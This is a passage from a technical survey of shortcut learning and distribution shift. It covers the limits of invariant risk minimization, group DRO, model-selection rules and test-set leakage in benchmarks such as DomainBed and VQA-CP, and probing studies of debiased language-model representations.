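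The colour model has the lower ordinary loss, 0.85 against 1.12 summed over both environments, so the shape model has the lower total only if λ is above about 19. For the original Coloured MNIST experiment, *Fishr* lists a λ of about 91,257, which the experimenters found by random search over 50 combinations of settings. A model that gives both labels a probability of 50% on every input also has derivatives of zero, and only the ordinary loss rules it out.

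### Where invariance fails

The penalty depends on one average per environment, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a case in which this does harm. In their version of the colour-and-shape problem, shape is right 90% of the time, while colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table gives the squared loss of three models in these environments and on a target where colour is right 10% of the time.

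| Model | Colour right 80% | Colour right 75% | Colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full invariance test | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the derivative test | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The last model is slightly overconfident when colour and shape agree and underconfident when they conflict. The two errors cancel, so the derivative is zero in both training environments. More environments of this type would not reveal these errors, because the derivative changes linearly with the percentage of examples in which colour is right, and if it is zero at two percentages, it is zero at all of them. The full test checks the confidence of each prediction separately, so it would reject the model. All three models predict the label that shape indicates, so they are equally accurate, but their confidence on the target differs a great deal.

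The full test can also fail if there are too few environments for the number of shortcuts. Suppose the original example has a second shortcut, texture, which is independent of the other features given the label. Colour is right 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, while texture is right 80% and then 90% of the time. A representation could record only shape and how many of the two shortcuts point to label A. If both do, the odds from the shortcuts are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1 for A in the first environment and 4 × 9 = 36 to 1 in the second. If only one does, the odds are even in both environments. The representation therefore passes the test even though it contains two shortcuts.

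A model that follows colour and texture when they agree and shape when they don't scores 91.5% in both training environments, so IRM selects it over the shape rule, which scores 75%. On a target where colour and texture are each right 10% of the time, the model scores 14.5%. A third training environment where each is right 70% of the time would reveal the problem, because the odds that the two shortcuts are right when they agree would fall to about 5 to 1.

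Arjovsky and colleagues' analysis of linear models gives a similar count. Each environment imposes one equation on the model's weights, so d weights and m environments leave a family of solutions with at least d − m dimensions. They prove that, in a particular class of linear problems, the invariant predictor can be identified if there are enough environments and they vary sufficiently. But Kamath and colleagues conclude that, without further conditions on the environments, a small range of them is generally not enough to find a predictor that is invariant over a broad class.

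Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that even a tiny penalty does not guarantee that a nonlinear model will generalize to the target. They constructed a model that behaves like the ideal invariant predictor on almost all the training data and like a model from standard training everywhere else. Its penalty is close to zero because so few training examples fall in the second region. When the target is far enough from every training environment, nearly all its inputs fall in that region, so the model does no better than standard training. They did not prove that training would find such a model.

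### Environments made from known artefacts

Real datasets often lack useful environment labels. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, made their own for a classifier that distinguishes melanoma from benign lesions. Photographs of skin often contain artefacts such as rulers, ink marks, hair and dark corners, which a model can use as shortcuts. The researchers labelled seven types of artefact, partly with automatic classifiers, and treated each combination of artefacts and diagnosis as one environment. They then trained on the resulting environments, more than 90 in total, with group DRO. Because the artefacts define the environments, these labels work like group labels for seven shortcuts at once.

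For a difficult test, they divided the images so that the correlations between artefacts and diagnosis were strong in training and mostly reversed in testing. The correlation between rulers and melanoma, for example, was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random melanoma scores higher than a random benign lesion. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, standard training reached 0.58, and group DRO reached 0.68.

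Bissoto and colleagues also replaced the skin around each lesion in the test images with random noise, which raised group DRO's score to 0.74. The same change raised the score of standard training to more than 0.72, so on this test hiding the artefacts helped more than using group DRO.

They then tested on four datasets from other sources. Group DRO helped at every level of training bias on PH2, where dark corners also appear. On Derm7pt's clinical photographs, which have a different style of ruler and few dark corners, it helped only when the training data was strongly biased. It did not help on Derm7pt's dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument. On PAD-UFES-20, which has ink marks like those in training, group DRO combined with noise was consistently better than standard training.

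Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the models learned to ignore the labelled artefacts without learning to rely on medically meaningful features. If so, the gains would depend on how closely a target's artefacts resemble those used to divide the training data. This fits the theory of group DRO, but four datasets cannot establish it, especially as they also differ in other ways, such as camera type.

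### Group labels in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods need fewer group labels but still depend on them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that early methods typically required group labels for the whole training set, which are often unavailable. Many newer methods use a small group-labelled validation set and retrain a model, often only its last layer, on examples that were difficult for a first model or that it misclassified.

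Wrong labels in the training data can make this selection fail, because mislabelled examples also look difficult. In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training images contradict the shortcut. If 10% of all labels were wrong, there would be about twice as many mislabelled images as images that contradict the shortcut.

Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, weights training examples by comparing them with a reference set, without using the model's errors. It builds the reference set from the labelled validation examples, with most of the weight on the rare groups. It then finds the way to turn the training distribution into the reference distribution with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty for matching two examples depends on the distance between their pretrained representations. Each training example i gets a number fᵢ that measures how much the total penalty would rise if the example counted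 slightly more. Its training weight is proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), so examples unlike the reference set count for less, and a smaller τ makes the differences sharper. POTER matches only examples with the same label, since otherwise a landbird over water could match a waterbird over water because of the background.

Jo and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods on standard benchmarks, with and without wrong labels. Their setup assumes that the target contains the same groups in new proportions, and that the validation set is a correctly labelled sample from the target. A developer therefore doesn't have to label the training set, but still needs labelled target data and must know which shortcut to record. Jo and colleagues also cite recent work on cases that break the usual assumptions, including several shortcuts at once, changes within the rare groups, and groups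 that are absent from training.

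## Test data in model selection and pretraining

POTER gets its information about the target from a labelled validation set. Many methods that use no target data in training get it the same way, when their developers tune hyperparameters. These are settings that training does not change, such as λ in IRM or γ in debiased focal loss. Developers train a model with each of several values and keep one. If they keep the model with the highest accuracy on target data, the target labels influence the final model, even though no target example contributed to the training loss.

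Whether a developer selects models on held-out training data or on target data can determine which model they keep. In the colour-and-shape example, with training environments where colour is right 90% and 80% of the time, IRM's objective favours the colour model when λ is below about 19 and the shape model when λ is higher. If a developer tries λ = 1 and λ = 100, the two models score 85% and 75% on held-out training data, so the developer keeps λ = 1 and with it the colour model. On data from a target with c = 0.1, they score 10% and 75%, so the developer keeps λ = 100. The training runs are the same in both cases. The target data is used only to choose between two values of λ, but the training data could not show which was better for the target.

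Selecting models by target accuracy does not always yield one that has learned the core feature. With product of experts on the same target, it favours a strongly overconfident bias-only model, because the main model then learns the reversed colour rule, which is more accurate on that target than the shape rule.

Methods that reduce the need for group labels during training often still need them for tuning. Just Train Twice, for example, trains without group labels but uses them in the validation set to choose its hyperparameters.

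### The three selection rules of DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. Any such rule assumes something about how the target distribution relates to the training data, just as the training method does. Many earlier papers did not explain how they chose hyperparameters, so readers could not rule out that the researchers had used the test data to choose them.

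DomainBed, the benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built, covers methods that train on several environments and then face a new one. Papers on this problem call the environments domains. The benchmark applies three selection rules:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside 20% of each training environment, pools these parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. It assumes that the target resembles the training environments.
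- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains one model per training environment, each time leaving that environment out and testing on it. It picks the hyperparameters with the highest average accuracy on the omitted environments, then trains a final model on all of them. It assumes that the training environments and the target are random draws from the same population of environments.
- **Oracle selection** picks the model with the highest accuracy on a validation sample from the target.

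Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include oracle selection to show what a method might achieve with a better selection rule, but they do not regard it as a valid way to benchmark methods. They restrict it because researchers with free access to labelled target data could train on them. They allow each method 20 queries, one for each combination of hyperparameters, and evaluate only the model at the end of training, which rules out early stopping on target data.

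The selection rules behave very differently on Coloured MNIST. Colour predicts the label correctly 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the dataset's three environments. DomainBed uses each in turn as the target, trains on the other two and averages the three accuracies. When the 10% environment is in the training data, colour is right only about half the time overall, so standard training learns shape. It learns colour when that environment is the target. Its accuracies should therefore be about 75%, 75% and 10%, which average 53%. With training-domain validation, standard training averaged 52.0% and IRM 51.8%.

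Selecting hyperparameters by leaving one domain out did worse, with accuracies of 34.2% for standard training and 36.3% for IRM. This is probably because only two environments are available for training, so each trial model sees just one. If colour is right 90% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, a model trained in either learns a colour rule that scores 10% in the other. Hyperparameters under which the network learns nothing score 50% on both, so they are selected instead. This would give accuracies of about 50%, 50% and 10% on the three test environments, or 37% on average.

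With oracle selection, accuracy rose to 58.5% for standard training and 70.2% for IRM. IRM could therefore find a model that mostly ignored colour, but identifying that model required target labels.

### The comparison with standard training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven image datasets. These included Coloured MNIST, rotated digits, photographs from wildlife cameras at different sites, and several collections that show the same kinds of object as photographs, paintings or sketches. For every method and target, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the average accuracy of six of the methods over the seven datasets. CORAL and MMD are variants of DANN without a discriminator, and in this study all three align the training environments with one another.

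| Method | Training-domain validation | Leaving one domain out | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

Under any one model-selection rule, no method beat standard training by more than a point. The choice of rule mattered more and could reverse a comparison. IRM trailed standard training by 1.0 point with training-domain validation but led by 0.3 points with oracle selection. Coloured MNIST accounts for this reversal. On the other six datasets combined, IRM trailed standard training under both rules.

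Standard training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the two. They credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. They add that other methods might gain from the same improvements, so the result does not refute the earlier papers, though it suggests that some of the published gains came from weak baselines.

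The averages also combine different kinds of shift. A method that helps only when a correlation reverses can help on just one of the seven datasets, Coloured MNIST, and only with oracle selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, and point out that a developer who wants a cartoon classifier would do better to label a few cartoons.

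At least one later method does better than standard training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, compared ten methods on five datasets from three pretrained starting points. SWAD, which looks for solutions where small parameter changes hardly affect the loss, came first each time, beating standard training by 2.0 to 3.3 points.

### How much oracle selection adds

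Yu and colleagues also measured the advantage of oracle selection directly. They used DomainNet, whose six domains are visual styles, and NICO++, whose six domains are backgrounds and conditions such as grass or dim light. They split each dataset's domains into two sets of three, trained on one set and tested on the other. Ordinary selection chose hyperparameters using held-out training data, while oracle selection took the highest test accuracy any hyperparameter combination reached.

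| Test domains | Ordinary selection | Oracle, one test domain at a time | Oracle, one model for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 39.94% | 40.76% | 40.47% |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 41.64% | 41.71% | 41.68% |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 74.28% | 75.54% | 75.01% |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 76.71% | 77.20% | 76.81% |

The advantage ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points when each test domain had its own hyperparameters, and from 0.04 to 0.73 points when one model was used for all three. Settings that happen to suit sketches may not suit photographs, so tuning for both at once helps less. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing every model on several domains.

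A one-point advantage is small in absolute terms but large compared with the differences between methods. In the ranking by Yu and colleagues that uses the usual pretrained network, the methods in second and sixth place are 1.3 points apart. If one paper used oracle selection and another did not, the order of their methods could easily change. Researchers can also use information about the target distribution without consulting the test data again, by restricting a new hyperparameter search to values that did well on the test data in earlier work.

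*HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reported that oracle selection had a slightly larger advantage over training-domain validation, nearly two points, for models that recognise human activities from wearable sensors. It tested 16 methods on six datasets, with shifts between people, sensor positions, datasets and periods of time. The methods ranked in much the same order under either form of selection, although standard training moved from 11th to 8th place when the network was convolutional. Replacing that network with a Transformer changed the order far more. ERM++, an improved version of standard training, fell from first place to 14th.

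Yu et al. and Lu et al. each used the same target data to choose a model and to report its accuracy. Their oracle figures therefore cannot be lower than the ordinary ones, and part of the advantage is due to chance.

The advantage of selecting models on target data is much larger when a shortcut reverses. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) includes three artificial tasks modelled on Coloured MNIST. Two use short videos of coloured digits, and one uses signals whose low frequencies act as the shortcut. With training-domain validation, all nine methods scored about 10%. With selection on the target, standard training averaged 23.7%, IRM 54.1%, and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, 54.7%.

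Guessing gives 50%, so these last two figures are weaker evidence for the methods than they appear. On the two video tasks, IRM and VREx scored between 49.7% and 52.7%, so they may have learned little beyond avoiding the shortcut. They did clearly better than chance only on the signals, with 58.8% and 63.7%, where the core feature alone would allow 75%. When a shortcut reverses, a model that has learned nothing beats one that has learned the shortcut, so oracle selection can pick a model that has learned nothing. On five real datasets of sensor recordings and videos, selection on the target raised standard training from 66.4% to 68.3%, and IRM and VREx did worse than standard training under both selection rules.

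Researchers have also looked for better ways to select models without target data. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained many image classifiers and tested how well various measurements on clean images identify the models that lose the least performance on damaged images. They scored each measurement by normalised regret, which is 0 if it picks the best model available and 1 if it picks the worst. Picking the model with the lowest loss on clean validation images scored 0.435, worse than the 0.394 from picking at random, while picking the one with the highest accuracy on the same images scored 0.178. The best measurement, how sharply the training loss rises when the parameters change slightly, scored 0.132.

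The better measurements differ by less than the uncertainty, and their ranking depends on a filter that Nakai and colleagues did not set in advance. They also aimed for a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on damaged images. A model that is mediocre on both can have a small gap, so these results do not show which measurement finds the most accurate model.

### Small validation sets

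A developer may have very few labeled target examples, or very few labeled examples that contradict the shortcut. If a model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy on n independent examples has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). The table applies this formula to a true accuracy of 80%. The last column is for a developer who compares 20 models that are all 80% accurate and make independent errors.

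| Minority examples in the validation set | Standard error | Average score of the best of 20 equal models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 points | 100% |
| 100 | 4 points | about 87% |
| 400 | 2 points | about 84% |

With two examples, the only possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%, and a model that is 80% accurate gets them with probabilities of 4%, 32% and 64%. If a second model is 60% accurate and the two models' errors are independent, the better model scores higher 46% of the time, the worse one scores higher 15% of the time, and they tie otherwise. With 100 examples, the worse model almost never scores higher. Very small sets occur in practice, and Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study includes a validation set with two minority examples.

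Selection by worst-group accuracy is especially prone to this error, because the group on which a model does worst usually has the fewest examples. A few dozen images in a validation set of several thousand can then decide the outcome. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the spread between their scores and makes the best of 20 less misleading than in the table. But when two models share most of their mistakes, the few examples on which they differ determine which one is selected.

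*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured how much selecting on test scores raises reported results, using 2,047 tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Choosing among models by their test scores raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average. Choosing the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045, and stopping training at the best test score raised it by 0.008. Roth attributes about 90% of the effect to noise at typical dataset sizes. The gain from choosing a seed disappeared by 5,000 rows, but some of the gain from choosing a model remained even at 100,000 because some models were better. The training and test data came from the same distribution, so these experiments do not measure the size of the effect under a distribution shift, but small test sets make scores noisy there too.

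A developer with 100 labelled target examples could use them to select a model, retrain the last layer or train the whole model. A method that needs the examples only for tuning should therefore be compared with methods that train on them.

### VQA-CP and random answers

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) examines how researchers working on VQA-CP, the dataset of questions about images that Clark and colleagues used, relied on the test set in ways that made their results almost uninterpretable.

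VQA-CP rearranges an earlier dataset, VQA v2. It sorts the questions into 65 types by their first few words, such as "Is there a", groups all examples with the same question type and answer, and assigns each group at random to the training or test set, while ensuring that most words in the test questions also appear in training. It was designed to penalise models that guess the usual answer from the question without looking at the image. But the procedure also nearly reversed the answer frequencies between the two sets, so if "yes" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, it tends to be rare in the test set.

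Teney and colleagues identify three faulty practices. One is relying on knowledge of how the dataset was split, which most published methods did. These methods weakened the link between question and answer, and some used the question types directly. One took the question types from the same annotations that the dataset's makers had used to split the data. Such methods would need considerable changes to handle, for instance, a bias in the images.

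VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers also used the test set for model selection. Even a method not designed to invert the training frequencies could end up doing so, because the settings that inverted them scored best.

In the remaining practice, researchers measured in-distribution accuracy by training a new copy of the model on VQA v2 and testing that copy, instead of testing the original model on held-out training data.

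To show what these practices allow, Teney and colleagues built several baselines that were never meant to be useful:

- **Random answers** looks up the question's type and draws an answer according to its frequency in the training data.
- **Inverted random answers** draws each answer with a probability proportional to one divided by its training frequency. If "yes" is right 80% of the time in training, it answers "no" 80% of the time. On a test set with exactly reversed frequencies, it would be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases.
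- **Top answer removed** takes an ordinary trained model, discards its preferred answer and gives the next best. For a yes/no question, this usually means giving the opposite answer.
- **The random-image regulariser** shows the model each question a second time with an image from another question, and penalises it for giving the correct answer a high probability. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

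The in-distribution columns in the table refer to 8,000 examples that Teney and colleagues held out from the training set. "Other" questions are those whose answer is not yes, no, or a number.

| Model | In-distribution: all | Yes/no | Number | Test: all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 37.62% | 70.10% | 32.79% | 10.44% | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% |
| Inverted random answers | 24.35% | 55.36% | 11.12% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% |
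| Standard training | 64.73% | 79.45% | 49.59% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% |
| Top answer removed | 30.90% | 44.12% | 25.00% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% |
| Random-image regulariser, λ = 5 | 59.28% | 70.66% | 43.06% | 51.15% | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% |
| Random-image regulariser, λ = 12 | 54.24% | 64.22% | 34.40% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% |

Inverted random answers beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, where the best earlier scores were 72.78% and 31.12%. This baseline uses only the first words of the question, not the image. It does not work on the other questions, which have too many possible answers to guess from. But a simple classifier can distinguish the three kinds of question with more than 99% accuracy, so a researcher who cared only about the benchmark could use random answers for yes/no and number questions and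 a trained model for the rest.

The regulariser is the most similar to the published methods. When Teney and colleagues chose λ by overall test accuracy, they got λ = 12, and accuracy rose from 38.82% with standard training to 55.37%. The best published method, the learned-mixin with entropy penalty, scored 52.01%. Almost all of the improvement came from yes/no and number questions. Accuracy on the other questions rose by 0.25 points, while in-distribution accuracy over all questions fell from 64.73% to 54.24%. Choosing λ by test accuracy on the other questions alone gave λ = 5. Accuracy on those questions then rose by 2.0 points, while in-distribution accuracy on the same kind of question fell by 2.3 points. Teney and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a real but small improvement in generalisation.

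The usual check, which trains a separate copy of the model on VQA v2, would have missed most of the damage. With λ = 12, that copy scored 57.24%, against 59.93% for standard training, an apparent drop of 2.7 points instead of 10.5. The method did most of its harm when the training data were unbalanced, and VQA v2 is balanced. It pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common and inverting their frequencies changes little. On yes/no questions in VQA v2, inverted random answers scored 64.11% and ordinary random answers 65.55%.

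Selecting on the test set affected more than the choice of λ. Since random answers can beat a trained model, a network may score best on the test set early in training, before it has learned the answer frequencies in the training set. Early stopping on the test set would keep that early version.

Teney and colleagues recommended measuring in-distribution accuracy with the same model, on 8,000 held-out training examples, and analysing only questions in the "other" category. For new benchmarks, they recommended several splits with different kinds and degrees of shift. Later benchmarks for other kinds of data follow some of this advice. WOODS and HAROOD cover many shifts and report results under oracle selection separately from those under training-domain validation, and Yu and colleagues score one model on several test domains.

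The reform is incomplete. Some 2025 papers on test-time adaptation still picked learning rates by their error on labelled target data, and POTER (2026) assumes a labelled validation sample from the target. These choices are harmless when the paper states them and gives every competing method the same data. Yu and colleagues apply the same standard to methods that claim to need no group labels. Researchers who tune such a method by worst-group accuracy should call the result oracle selection.

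### Target domains in the pretraining data

A model can also receive information about the target during pretraining. Most image models in this research start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains labelled photographs. When researchers train on sketches and paintings and use photographs as the unseen target, the network has already been trained on many photographs, often with labels for the same kinds of object.

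Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing two ways of using a pretrained network. Linear probing trains only a new last layer, while fine-tuning updates the whole network and so depends more on the new training data. If linear probing does as well as fine-tuning on the target distribution, the pretrained features probably account for most of the accuracy.

On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, the two scored about the same when the target was photographs (97.7% and 97.4%), but when the target was sketches, linear probing scored 45.9% and fine-tuning 77.1%. In most cases, linear probing did better the more closely the target images resembled ImageNet.

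Good pretrained features could produce this pattern without any overlap, because fine-tuning can damage features that already work on the target. Yu and colleagues mention this explanation. They also tried networks pretrained on images without labels, and for these, fine-tuning beat linear probing, by 57.3% to 43.4% on Office-Home for one network. They conclude that pretraining without labels leaks less. But some of these networks did very badly with linear probing everywhere, so their features may be less suited to it.

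The choice of pretraining changed the ranking of methods. Fishr, a method that seeks invariance across environments, ranked third of ten with ordinary ImageNet pretraining but eighth with label-free pretraining, while RSC rose from seventh to second. Yu and colleagues compared both rankings with one for networks trained from scratch and found a rank correlation of 0.26 for ordinary pretraining and about 0.6 for label-free pretraining. These results support their concern about ordinary pretraining but don't settle it, because there were only ten methods and many were separated by less than a point.

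Overlap with test data is harder to rule out for models trained on web data. CLIP was trained on images and their captions, and can classify pictures by comparing them with written class names. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that its training data probably included most of the domains in existing benchmarks. They cite earlier work in which retraining CLIP on cleaner data lowered its accuracy under distribution shift. They also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. The fine-tuned model did worse on datasets that were less similar to ImageNet (correlation −0.76).

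However, that correlation is weak evidence of overlap. The score combines how unfamiliar the images and the class names are, and the image part alone had a correlation of only −0.10. The score also measures distance from ImageNet, which gives little information about what CLIP saw in pretraining.

In a more direct test, Son and colleagues tried to make CLIP forget the domains in DomainNet. They trained it until a classifier could not tell its representations of DomainNet images from those of random noise, while continuing ordinary training on captioned images to preserve its other abilities. A control model received only the ordinary training. The model trained to forget was less accurate than the control on clipart (53.0% against 67.0%) and sketches (45.5% against 57.2%). But accuracy also fell on ImageNet, from 52.0% to 48.8%, and on the 33 datasets, from 49.7% to 45.5%. Training a model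 to treat clipart as noise will damage its ability to recognise clipart whether or not clipart was in the original data. Only retraining without those images, which Son and colleagues consider too expensive, would show how CLIP performs on a domain it has never seen.

Collecting broad pretraining data is a legitimate way to make a model accurate on the target distribution, since pretraining that covers the target largely removes the shift. Yu and colleagues agree that developers who want the best performance should use the strongest pretrained network available. They object only to crediting a training method with accuracy that came from the pretraining data. Much of last-layer retraining's success on Waterbirds, for instance, comes from ImageNet pretraining.

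Pretraining helps only to the extent that its data covers the target distribution. Yu and colleagues point to medicine, where distribution shifts are common and where privacy and cost make it hard to collect enough varied data. Broad data also may not stop a model from relying on a shortcut. If the web contains far more pictures of waterbirds on water than on land, a larger sample will preserve that imbalance. A developer whose target is a particular hospital therefore still needs labelled slides from that hospital, not just good results on a benchmark of public photographs, to find out whether pretraining has helped.

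## What debiasing does to a model's representations

A model's predictions can pass every test for reliance on a shortcut while its representation still contains the shortcut. Evaluating a debiased model therefore means checking separately whether the representation contains the shortcut, whether the prediction uses it, and whether the core features are available to the last layer.

Suppose the representation in the colour-and-shape example consists of two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, each +1 if the feature indicates label A and −1 if it indicates label B. The best last layer for the training data multiplies colour by log 9 (about 2.2) and shape by log 3 (about 1.1), and the sum is the log odds of A. Colour always outweighs shape, so the model follows the colour rule and scores 10% on the target with c = 0.1. If a developer refits the last layer on balanced groups, the weight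 on colour falls to 0 and accuracy rises to 75%. Refitting doesn't change the representation, so colour is just as easy to read from it. If the representation had stored only colour, no last layer could have followed the shape rule.

### Probes and description length

Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a representation contains a feature. They freeze the model, compute its representations of many examples, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the feature from them. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the feature is present in a form that a simple classifier can read.

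A probe's accuracy alone can mislead, because the probe may learn the task by itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also gave each word a fixed random tag, which the probe could only memorise. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%).

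Their alternative measures how much data the probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose two people have the representations of n examples, but only one knows the labels, which are the values of the feature. She has to send the labels to the other person in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels and she uses no model, each label takes log₂ K bits, so the uniform code length is n log₂ K.

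With an online code, she sends the labels in blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n. The first block goes by the uniform code. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block, where a label that the probe gives a probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain the probe after every block. The total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁),

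where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. Compression is the uniform code length divided by the online code length.

For example, 1,000 binary labels might be split into blocks that end at labels 100, 500 and 1,000. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, those blocks take 61 and 37 bits, and compression is 1,000/198, or about 5.1. With another representation, the probability might be only 0.6 in the second block but still 0.95 in the third. The second block then takes 295 bits, and compression falls to 2.3. Both probes end up equally good, but the feature is easier to learn from the first representation, which means it has higher extractability.

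In the ELMo experiment, encoding the real tags took 173,000 bits and encoding the random tags took 302,000, so code length ranked them correctly, while accuracy did not.

### Probing debiased language models

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) used this measure to test whether debiasing removes a shortcut from BERT's representation. They trained BERT on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER in the standard way and with three debiasing methods: debiased focal loss, product of experts and confidence regularisation. Confidence regularisation trains a new model to imitate an ordinary one whose predictions have been softened using a bias-only model.

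Some bias-only models used hand-built overlap features or just the hypothesis (in FEVER, the claim). Others were general models too weak to learn much beyond shortcuts, either TinyBERT (4.4 million parameters) or a BERT trained on a few hundred to a few thousand examples. Every main model was trained with five random seeds.

The probes were linear classifiers, and each had to answer one yes-or-no question about a pair of sentences:

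- Does the hypothesis or claim contain one of 27 negative words, such as "no", "never" or "can't"?
- Does every word of the hypothesis occur in the premise?
- Is the hypothesis a subsequence of the premise?

Mendelson and Belinkov balanced the data so that half of the answers were yes. The table gives their results for word overlap on MNLI. The last column is the main model's accuracy on the HANS pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but isn't entailed by it.

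| Model (bias-only model in brackets) | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | not tested |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4% | not tested |
| Standard training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts (overlap features) | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Confidence regularisation (BERT trained on a small subset) | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
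| Debiased focal loss (TinyBERT, trained jointly) | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

The probing set had 18,542 training examples, so the uniform code needs 18,542 bits. A compression of 3.2 means about 5,794 bits, and 4.9 means about 3,784. A probe therefore needed about a third fewer bits to learn word overlap from the representation of the model that did much better on HANS. All eight debiased models had higher compression and did better on HANS than the model with standard training. For the subsequence shortcut, the same version of debiased focal loss raised compression from 3.2 to 4.7 and accuracy on the matching HANS pairs from 6.5% to 57.6%.

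Strengthening debiasing within a single method had a similar effect. When Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4, the overlap and subsequence biases both became easier to extract from the model's representations.

The results for negation words were less uniform. On FEVER, debiasing raised compression only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. On MNLI, it raised compression from 2.42 to between 2.60 and 2.85, but three of the seven debiased models did slightly worse on the hard test set than the model with standard training. Across the seven models, the correlation between the gain in compression and the gain in accuracy was −0.26. Debiasing can thus make a shortcut easier to extract from a model's representations without making its predictions more robust.

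Debiasing can improve robustness while making a shortcut less extractable, as it did for two models trained on SNLI. With standard training, compression for word overlap was 4.6 and accuracy on the HANS pairs was 48.4%. Confidence regularisation lowered compression to 4.2 and raised accuracy to 62.0%. Debiased focal loss with a frozen TinyBERT lowered compression to 4.1 and raised accuracy to 55.7%.

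Mendelson and Belinkov calculated seven correlations between extractability and robustness across all datasets and shortcuts. Six were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. But none of the seven is significant at the usual 5% level, because each was calculated from only six to eight models. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 with eight models, or 0.81 with six, to be significant. The evidence that debiased models usually have a more extractable shortcut than standard ones is stronger than the evidence that the most robust models have the most extractable shortcut.

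### Why a shortcut might become easier to extract

Mendelson and Belinkov found the same trends when they repeated the probing separately for each label, which counts against the explanation that the probe detects the label instead of the shortcut. Without this control, a probe could partly guess word overlap from any representation that separates entailed pairs from the rest, because overlap is correlated with entailment in MNLI.

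Debiasing might also make all kinds of linguistic information easier to extract. The study tested this by probing the MNLI models for nine general properties, such as the tense of the main verb and whether its subject is singular or plural. For all nine, average compression was slightly higher in debiased models than after standard training. The increase was only 1% to 7% for eight of them. For the other, sentence length, the standard model's results varied too much between runs to tell how large the increase was. Compression for word overlap rose by 13% to 53%, so a general improvement can explain only a small part of that rise.

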